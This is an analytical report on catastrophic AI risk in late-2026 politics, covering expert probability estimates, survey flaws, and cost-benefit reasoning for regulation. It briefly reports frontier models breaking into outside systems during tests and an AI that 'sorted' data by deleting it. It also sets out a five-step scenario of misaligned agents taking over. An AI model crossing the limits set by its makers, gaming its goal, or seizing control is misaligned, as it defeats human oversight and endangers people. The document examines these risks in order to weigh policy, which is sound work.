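# Catastrophic AI risk in public and political life, and whether a small probability justifies political action

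## The argument in brief and the background it needs

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI), through misuse or loss of human control, causes deaths or damage on the scale of a great war or worse. Researchers have discussed it for decades, and in late 2026 it is also part of ordinary politics in the United States. On 30 November Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted the time to strengthen security and improve alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as people intend. Two days later Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and might threaten the existence of humanity. Much of his statement, printed in NDTV Profit's *'AI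 Is A National Emergency'*, quotes people who build the technology. The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had recently resigned from Anthropic, had already written that workers in the industry believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Others call this alarmism. Jensen Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train many of the most powerful models. He sees a "0% chance" that the world ends in 2030 and thinks it is irresponsible to scare people, according to the Financial Express article *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*.

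One argument in the debate over AI risk is that even a small chance of catastrophe obliges citizens and leaders to press for protective measures. The argument is meant to hold no matter who is right about the odds. Most of the measures concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### Two routes to catastrophe

One route to catastrophe is misuse. Releasing a deadly virus takes skills that few people have, and a capable model might supply them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that someone could try to make something like COVID or a worse influenza, and that the company's modelling suggested this might be possible, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. He did not report an actual attack. Misuse also includes attacks on the computer networks that run banks,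 hospitals or power supplies. It is hard to prevent because the dangerous skills are often useful ones. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for such dangers, says in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that a model able to help with a biological weapon could usually help with vaccines too.

The other route is AI that acts outside human control. The British magazine New Humanist traces the fear to two ideas. The first is that a system may end up with goals that differ from ours (misalignment). The second is that more resources and fewer obstacles help to reach any goal (instrumental convergence), and people can be both resource and obstacle. The worry grows with superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all mental work, because people might be unable to stop it. Some evidence on the early steps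 emerged in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Several of these break-ins happened during security tests, and Meta blamed a faulty test set-up that had let its model reach the internet. The incidents show models crossing limits that their makers had set, or thought they had set. They do not show a system that could resist everyone who wanted to switch it off, which a catastrophe would also require.

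Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. An engineered epidemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. Extinction would kill everyone and also prevent every later generation from existing, which some philosophers count as by far the greater loss. Speakers often switch between catastrophic and existential risk as if they were the same. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) repeats Amodei's "1 in 4 chance" that things go "really, really badly". That figure often appears next to talk of extinction, but it is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

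### Four premises and a conclusion

Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. The probability of an AI catastrophe is not negligible.
2. The loss would be so large that even a small probability makes a large expected loss, that is, the probability multiplied by the size of the loss.
3. Available measures would lower the probability at an acceptable cost.
4. Political pressure makes those measures more likely.
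5. So citizens and leaders should press for them.

A little notation shows how the parts depend on each other. Suppose that pressure raises the chance that a government adopts some measure by *q*, that the measure lowers the probability of catastrophe by *r*, that the catastrophe would cost *L* and the measure *C*. On a plain expected-value reckoning, pressing is worth its own cost *c* when

*q* × (*r* × *L* − *C*) > *c*.

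The level of risk enters this calculation only as an upper limit on *r*, because no measure can remove more risk than there is. By this reasoning, someone who thinks catastrophe very likely but impossible to prevent has no reason to press for any measure, while someone who puts the risk at one in a hundred and knows of a cheap remedy has good reason to press for it.

Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025). "P(doom)" is the popular name for such an estimate, which is a stated degree of belief and not a measured frequency. Soon afterwards he published a companion essay arguing that people can support AI safety without being "AI doomers", roughly those who think disaster likely. He gives five reasons. First, a low risk is still a risk. Second, a person who thinks the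 chance is tiny may be mistaken. Third, the innovation lost through too much caution is a smaller loss than the catastrophe that too little could allow. Fourth, safety and technical progress can go together. Fifth, voters will demand regulation anyway once AI takes their jobs, so people who like the technology should help write it.

In the essay, Robins takes the survival of humanity to be worth at least ten times annual world output of about $100 trillion, or $1 quadrillion. Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is then worth $1 trillion, and he concludes that someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand should be willing to pay that much. This values each life at about $125,000, which is low compared with the roughly $10 million the United States government will spend to prevent one expected death. The weakness in the argument is that spending $1 trillion is justified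 only if it removes the whole risk. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $100 billion.

His appeal to caution has a different fault. Robins weighs a finite loss against one he treats as nearly infinite, which stays nearly infinite however small the probability he multiplies it by. The same reasoning would apply to a chance of one in a billion. The point about regulation doesn't depend on an estimate of extinction, and would hold even for a reader who put the chance at zero.

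### What "small" means

Robins soon raised his small estimate to 17.42 percent. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), he attributes most of the rise to a change of method and only a modest part to new evidence. His own chain of reasoning gave 42.22 percent. He averaged this with 0.88 percent, the median answer for 2050 from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. He gave their answer a weight of 60 percent and his own 40 percent (0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 42.22 ≈ 17.42), and he admits that the weighting is largely arbitrary. The average also mixes two questions, because the superforecasters were estimating the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, which need not mean extinction.

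In fourteen months, a careful amateur's estimate rose from a chance that most people would call small to roughly one in six, the odds of Russian roulette. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the same comparison when speaking to AP. It fits only estimates near the top of the range. The table applies Robins's $1 quadrillion and a world population of 8 billion to four probabilities of extinction.

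| Estimated probability | Expected deaths among people now alive | Most that removing the whole risk is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | $100 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | $10 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | $1 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | $1 million |

If the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 10, the argument hardly needs premise 2. Nobody would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing, and even a person with no interest in future generations has enough reason to worry. At 1 in 100, the expected loss is still enormous, and the dispute moves to whether the measures work and what they cost. At 1 in 1,000, measures that are cheap or clearly effective are still justified, but a costly measure that removes only a small part of the risk may not be, and other dangers compete for the same money and attention. At 1 in a billion, the expected loss would not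 justify funding a small research office for long. A defender who still wanted sweeping measures would have to count a larger loss, perhaps by including everyone who might ever live. That moves the argument towards Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny probability of a huge payoff seems to compel an absurd choice.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so the evidence for premise 1 consists of forecasts, tests of what models can do, incidents such as this summer's break-ins, and reasoning about how a disaster would unfold. Critics find this evidence weak. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that there is no standard argument for them to answer. One reader replied that it is unreasonable to accept only empirical evidence. Both have a point. Reasoning can count as evidence, but a story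 about machines that do not yet exist is hard to check. Listing the premises separately at least gives critics specific claims to dispute.

Premise 2 depends on population and world output, which anyone can look up, and on harder moral questions that no experiment will settle, above all how much people in the distant future should count.

Premise 3 calls for engineering and economics, and it is really many premises, one for each measure. Amodei's proposals alone make five. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on his November essay, lists them:

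- Companies would assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and would publish serious incidents.
- Government bodies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and authorities could block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
- A company would wait some 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
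- Authorities could stop the training or use of models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities.

The waiting period responds to the worry that AI will build better AI faster than people can examine it. According to WPXI, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's own help was much of the reason. OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass people, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Evidence that an audit works does little to show whether such a cap would work, and less to show whether a ban would.

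Polls, election results and the history of earlier campaigns bear on premise 4. In a September poll by AP and NORC, a research institute, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But public support is not always enough to pass a law. According to New Humanist, four in five Americans supported a California bill on frontier models in 2024, but it failed after heavy lobbying by the industry. Premise 4 is also about "those measures" in particular, and pressure might instead produce a hasty law quite unlike the one that the evidence for premise 3 supports.

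Reaching the conclusion requires a moral judgement about what citizens and leaders owe to others. It also requires the assumption that pressing for political action does not cause enough harm to cancel the benefit.

### Four positions

Sanders is working for legislation that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. His statement allows that the critics may be right but says that he would rather be safe than sorry. This is the argument above with most of premise 3 left out, since this kind of safety also has drawbacks. His comparison with a restaurant that makes its customers ill is also weak, because the inspector acts on harm that has already happened, while the question with AI is whether to act on a forecast. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, is more open about the odds. In *Cutting AI Safety down to size*, she grants that things may turn out fine without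 any intervention, and asks why anyone should need a guarantee of catastrophe before supporting a pause.

Amodei would slow AI development but not halt it. He thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states might develop the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He accepts premises 1 and 2 as fully as Sanders does, but they disagree about premise 3, particularly about the downsides of a halt.

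A third option is to wait for evidence. A Washington Post editorial, summarised in The Week, argued that people who work on AI have no special knowledge of what future machines will become, and asked for "humility and patience". Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal for federal law, would have large developers publish how they test for danger while states refrain for three years from several kinds of AI law. The case for waiting depends largely on whether evidence will arrive in time. Robins gives some reason to think it will. He reads the recent incidents as a sign that dangers will emerge gradually, and he has raised his estimate of the chance that people would catch and stop a rogue system from 20 to 30 percent, though he still thinks they would more likely fail.

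The last position is that talk of extinction is itself harmful, though the people who hold it disagree about why. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI laboratory Google Brain, calls the warnings "much more science fiction than science" and says they could distract from practical safety work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. Huang fears that gloom scares people away from the investments that make AI safer, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*. Investors do not seem frightened so far, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei called for a slowdown. Huang also suspects that companies asking for a slowdown want relief from liability for the harm they cause, but Amodei's November essay asks lawmakers to keep that liability in place.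 A speaker's motives, including Huang's, affect how far to trust what he says, but they do not change how the models behave.

The more serious worry, raised in New Humanist, is that frightened democracies adopt emergency powers and keep them after the fear has passed. The magazine still sees a role for government, through laws that are open, proportionate and reversible. Fear can also drive individuals to violence. *On AI Doom* describes a man who threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and who carried papers predicting near-certain extinction. His premise was that extinction was nearly certain, so an argument from a small chance does not support what he did. But a public warning also reaches people who will not distinguish a small chance from near-certainty, and the risk that one of them turns violent is among the drawbacks of pressing for political action.

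## How likely experts say a catastrophe is, and what such numbers are worth

Defenders of premise 1, that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not negligible, usually cite experts, many of whom have estimated that probability. The estimates range from zero to 70 percent, partly because the experts disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

### Surveys of AI researchers

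The longest series of answers comes from AI Impacts, a research project that in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 polled people who publish at leading AI conferences. It did not release the 2024 results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In the question that newspapers quote most, respondents estimate the probability that future advances in AI will lead to human extinction or to "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An outcome in which people survived but lost all say over their future would count. The question has no time limit, so an answer of 10 percent could refer to the next decade or the next thousand years.

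For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median answer was 10 percent, but the mean was 18.3 percent because a minority gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question combined, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

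A year earlier the median had been 5 percent. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,321 answered this version of the question. Their mean answer was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The median was also 5 percent in 2016 and 2022, according to *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), while a similar question in another survey produced 2 percent.

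Opinion shifted less than the doubling of the median from 5 to 10 percent suggests. The mean rose by only about two points, and people probably favour round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. The answers are also old, since respondents gave them in December 2024, before the models of 2025 and 2026 and this summer's break-ins.

Many of these researchers worry more about other things. Portfolio reports that 83 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. While 34 percent said faster AI progress over the next five years would make them more hopeful, the same share said slower progress would. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. A person can give extinction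 a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something else from day to day. But someone who took that chance seriously would probably mention it, so the result suggests that some respondents do not take their own estimates very seriously.

In a smaller-scale, more recent poll, Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026 but did not ask them for probabilities. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 percent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3 percent found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8 percent found it not at all plausible.

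### Forecasters, panels and individuals

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated several risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, reports the results. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, about eight times the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1 percent or less. Both groups thought a catastrophe short of extinction was several times more likely than extinction.

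Participants were offered money for changing other people's minds, but few people changed theirs. In a follow-up study, the institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI, so more discussion may not bring the estimates closer together.

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports another estimate, produced for the MIT AI Risk Initiative by a panel of more than 270 experts. They saw a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds further safeguards. The source appears to be *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the others' answers. Only nine of its 272 participants reported working at a frontier AI company. The panel's threshold for catastrophe was more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in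 losses. A single severe hurricane can cause losses that large, so an event could meet the threshold and still be far milder than a great war.

Individuals have given higher estimates. Amodei put a "1 in 4 chance" on things going "really, really badly", without defining that or giving a date. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade is greater than 10 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports his estimate, but the summary above the article says "this decade" instead of "within the next decade", which shortens his ten years to three or four. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him.

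*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two estimates that are higher still. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent but gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Other prominent warnings include no number. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

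Low figures from named sceptics are harder to find. Huang's "0% chance" that the world ends in 2030 is one, but most sceptics reject the idea of estimating a probability. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that nobody can test the prediction. In the same article, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, says an attempt to build a deadly virus would more likely fail than succeed, because each step depends on exact conditions. Neither gives a probability. Any collection of individual estimates will therefore overrepresent worried people.

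| Who answered, and when | Event | Horizon | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction through AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction through AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
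| MIT panel, 2026 | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, without more safeguards | Five years | 10% |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills everyone | Potentially a decade | 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Human extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, 2026 | Human extinction, without regulation or a slowdown | Three years | 70% |
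| Jensen Huang, 2026 | The world ends | In 2030 | 0% |

The table lists 10 percent four times, for at least three different events. The MIT panel's 10 percent is compatible with the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. Huang's zero covers a single year, so someone who expected disaster in 2045 could agree with it. Other differences reflect real disagreement. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years is more than 26 times the median superforecaster's estimate for most of a century.

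Most of the estimates also come without stated assumptions about what people will do in the meantime. A reader of AI as Normal Technology illustrates the problem with an asteroid. If astronomers found one heading for Earth, the chance of extinction might be low because governments would try to deflect it, but it would be foolish to conclude that nobody needs to. Similarly, an expert who expects strong regulation may give a low figure, though the risk without regulation would be much higher. Williams and the MIT panel state their conditions, but the AI Impacts question has none, so two respondents who agree about the technology may give different answers because they expect different political responses.

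### Where such a number comes from

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers. This does not work for an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar cases. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe present systems, and the worry is about future ones.

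A forecaster can also build a model and calculate. Astronomers do this for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency, so they can work out how often a very large one should arrive, though nobody has seen one. A model of AI catastrophe usually multiplies the chances of several steps. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives an example with five:

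- People build AI with general human-level ability (95 percent).
- They make powerful agents out of it before alignment becomes easy (65 percent).
- Alignment fails in some of those agents (20 percent).
- The misaligned agents are able to take over (50 percent).
- No well-aligned AI stops them (15 percent).

Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplied together, they give 0.93 percent, or about 1 in 100. Every input is a guess, and a more worried person might raise the third figure to 60 percent and the last to 50, which would give 9.3 percent. A commenter on the same essay objects that there are many routes to disaster and many companies building AI, so a calculation for one route understates the total. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, treats the inputs as uncertain instead of fixing them, and gives a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for a catastrophe from AI that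 has escaped control.

The third way is judgment, where a person weighs everything they know and names a figure. Nearly all the numbers in the table come from judgment, and in a sense chatbots' answers do too. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and got a median of 10 percent, with nine-tenths of the models between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. These answers should not count as further evidence, because the models have probably absorbed published polls from their training data. Of their explanations, 18 percent referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

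### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of the three methods gives a probability fit for public policy. Past frequencies don't help because nothing like extinction through AI has happened before. Models fail because there is no theory of technological progress and politics comparable to the physics of asteroids. That leaves judgment, which produces figures they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". The forecasters in the tournament explained their reasoning at length, and Narayanan and Kapoor found in it the same speculation about superintelligent machines that anyone might offer.

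People often trust a weather forecaster without seeing the method, because the forecaster has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record is almost no reason to trust a forecast of AI catastrophe. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other reports it unless it is below 1 percent, in which case she says 1 percent, even if the true probability is one in a million. It would take a very long time to tell them apart by their scores.

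If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cautious forecaster, who never goes below 1%, is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and by less than one percentage point each time. Under the logarithmic score, a common way of marking forecasts, a floor of ε (here 0.01) lowers her average by an amount on the order of ε². Luck also moves the average, and its effect shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting the difference takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, another common measure, it takes 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. No one will ever make that many forecasts, so although superforecasters have shown that they are good at predicting elections and wars, we cannot tell from their records whether they exaggerate very small risks a thousandfold.

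Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters tend to overestimate the risk. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and then hear the belief repeated by colleagues. Among those who work on AI safety, giving a high figure can be a way to show commitment. Under logarithmic scoring, the penalty for giving zero to an event that then happens is also infinite, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose the upper end of the range. This incentive is weaker for extinction than for other rare events, since nobody would be left to apply the penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are also reasons for underestimates, but set them aside because they place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom.

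That burden is central to their case. They argue that a government should not limit freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They say it should instead choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible, and should not restrict AI development.

### The replies

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, answered them in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), published on the legal site Lawfare. He observes that governments have never waited for exact probabilities. They have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification using estimates that were partly guesswork, though he concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater. He adds that if a law could never rest on a belief that reasonable people reject, much existing law would have to go. He seems right about this, because a legislature does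 not need every reasonable citizen to agree before it sets a speed limit or approves a vaccine programme.

He also argues that the experts' figures have some basis, because the catastrophe can be split into steps that each have some precedent. Machines already outperform people at chess and many other tasks. AI systems have already pursued goals in ways that their designers did not want, such as one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it. Human beings have driven many less capable species extinct. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates. These examples show that each step is possible, and an alien invasion has no comparable evidence behind it. But they do not establish how probable any step is, and changing the estimates for two steps in the five-step calculation above can raise the result from 1 to 9 percent.

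Tokson also relies on the claim that most AI experts give extinction or its equivalent at least a 10 percent chance. When he wrote, Grace and colleagues had found that the share ranged from 38 to 51 percent depending on how the question was worded, with only one wording producing a majority. The 2024 survey has since found a share of 51 percent for its three versions of the question combined, so the claim now has somewhat better support, though the majority is very slim.

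Several readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a different reply, that if the estimates are unreliable, nobody can show that the risk is one in a million any more than that it is 10 percent. Wide uncertainty can also raise the figure that matters for a decision. If a person finds 0.1, 1 and 10 percent equally believable, the middle value is 1 percent, but the average is 3.7 percent, and a calculation of expected loss uses the average. This arithmetic can be abused, because anyone can raise the average by including a high number. There has to be some independent reason to take the high number seriously, and the precedents that Tokson lists are at least a start.

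People who refuse to give a number may still act as though they had one. Suppose that a government turns down a $10 billion programme which it believes would halve the risk of extinction. If humanity's survival is worth Robins's $1 quadrillion, the government is acting as though the risk were below 1 in 50,000. It may doubt that the programme would work, but then it is judging the probability of success. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on such judgments to some extent. They mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with an estimate of 15 percent, and say that this is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic. That puts their own threshold for optimism near 0.015 percent, or 1 in 6,700. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and it is hard to see how they could know that without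 comparing the likelihood of different outcomes.

In *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends stating beliefs about the progress of AI as probabilities, because others can then check later who was right. This works for milestones, such as when a system will pass a given test, but it will not show who was right about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts about milestones.

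These replies answer only part of their case. A government can reasonably act on rough judgments when it asks companies to publish their safety tests, but if it closes down an industry, it owes the people who lose by it a better justification than the median of a poll. Some decision rules need no probabilities, but they have their own difficulties.

### Which way the numbers lean

Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, down from about 15 percent in 2023. Worried people may be keener to answer a survey about the effects of AI, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of this sort. About 40 percent of respondents had given at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. In the discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the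 rest, the true share would still be a little under 20 percent. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, which would bias the results in the other direction, because they now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names.

The wording of a question also affects the answers, and a better sample would not fix that. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the project asked about extreme outcomes in four ways. The median answer was 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the fourth, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the narrower and broader versions, so the inconsistency is in the group's answers rather than any one person's. In the 2024 survey, researchers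 gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when every occupation could be automated, they said 2098. Since two descriptions of nearly the same event produced dates 56 years apart, a difference between 5 and 10 percent on extinction deserves little attention.

The heads of AI companies have interests that could push their risk estimates up or down. A high estimate can lead investors to believe that the product is powerful, and it can help bring in rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford. A low one helps the companies avoid regulation and lawsuits. The Los Angeles Times reports that Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accuses the two companies of playing down the power of what they are building. Outsiders can't tell which pressure is stronger for a given executive, so it seems safer to give executives'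 estimates little weight and examine their reasons instead.

### The range that remains

If we set aside the individual statements, four group medians remain. For extinction by 2100, the median was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. For extinction or permanent disempowerment at any time, the median among researchers was 5 percent and later 10 percent. The range of about 0.4 to 10 percent shows where informed opinion is centred, but the true risk could lie outside it. No group has shown any skill at forecasting such an event, so nobody can refute someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 10,000. But that person has no better record and would need strong reasons to be sure.

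The bottom of the range is about 1 in 260. That is the chance of extinction alone, so the chance of a catastrophe, which includes extinction, is at least as high. Premise 1 requires only that the probability is not negligible, and most people would not call a 1 in 260 chance of everyone dying negligible. The evidence is too weak to support anything more exact. A better estimate is needed only for measures that would not be worthwhile at 0.4 percent. If a measure is worthwhile only at 10 percent, the case for it depends on a number that nobody can check.

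## Expected loss and cost-benefit analysis

Premise 2 is that the loss from an AI catastrophe would be so large that even a small probability of one makes the expected loss large. Governments already calculate expected losses for smaller dangers. When a US agency considers a new rule on car brakes or factory smoke, it estimates how many deaths the rule would prevent, assigns each a dollar value, and compares the total with the rule's cost. President Reagan made such comparisons compulsory in 1981, according to the Salata Institute's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*. The same method works for AI without any appeal to future generations or infinite losses.

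### What a small reduction in risk is worth

The sum per death is the value of a statistical life. It reflects what people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying, not the price of any particular person. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This report uses $10 million as a round figure, but the US Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that European agencies mostly get the figure by asking people, while American agencies mostly study how much more employers pay for dangerous work.

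The benefit of a safety measure is then

benefit = *r* × *N* × *V*

where *r* is the risk reduction, *N* the number of people exposed and *V* the value of a statistical life. As an illustration, suppose that a measure cuts the risk of human extinction from 0.10 to 0.09 percent. The reduction is 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. There are about 340 million Americans, so the measure prevents 34,000 expected American deaths:

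0.0001 × 340 million × $10 million = $340 billion

That is $1,000 per American. The figure leaves out future generations and the 96 percent of the world's population living outside the United States. Even so, it is a very large sum for a reduction in risk that no opinion poll or forecasting contest could detect.

A cut from 10.00 to 9.99 percent would be worth the same $340 billion, though a large risk may be easier to reduce by a given amount than a small one.

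Cost-benefit analysis has recently lost some support in Washington. ABC News (2026) reported that in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules for fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain. The agency's head, Lee Zeldin, said it would still consider lives saved. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method for pricing health risks, called a zero value for those lives "unprecedented", according to Planet Detroit. An agency that considers deaths from air pollution too uncertain to value in dollars is unlikely to accept a dollar value for deaths from superintelligence. But omitting an uncertain benefit has the same effect as valuing it at zero, and zero is seldom the best estimate.

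### A package that passes the test

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply the method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 17 percent (1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is spread evenly. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

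These inputs tend to be high. Ord's 10 percent for AI is one person's judgement, and it is higher than the median estimates for extinction by 2100 from both superforecasters and AI experts. The nuclear figure assumes that every full-scale war would kill 5 billion people, though Shulman thinks a famine on that scale is less likely than some researchers believe.

Their argument doesn't need the whole 1.85 percent, however. They list measures that the US government could pay for, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, arms-control work, and research on AI safety and governance. They estimate the cost at about $320 billion over ten years and round it up to $400 billion. They then assume that the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. They defend this figure with a thought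 experiment about a great many worlds that match ours in everything we know and differ in what we don't. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of those worlds.

Shulman and Thornley make the calculation deliberately strict. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion out of 9 billion people gives each person a 5 in 9 chance of dying, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range at the time, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit comes only after ten years, and they discount the benefit at 7 percent a year. That leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. Both sums exceed the cost. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points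 is a better estimate of the reduction in risk. With that figure, a standard value of life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

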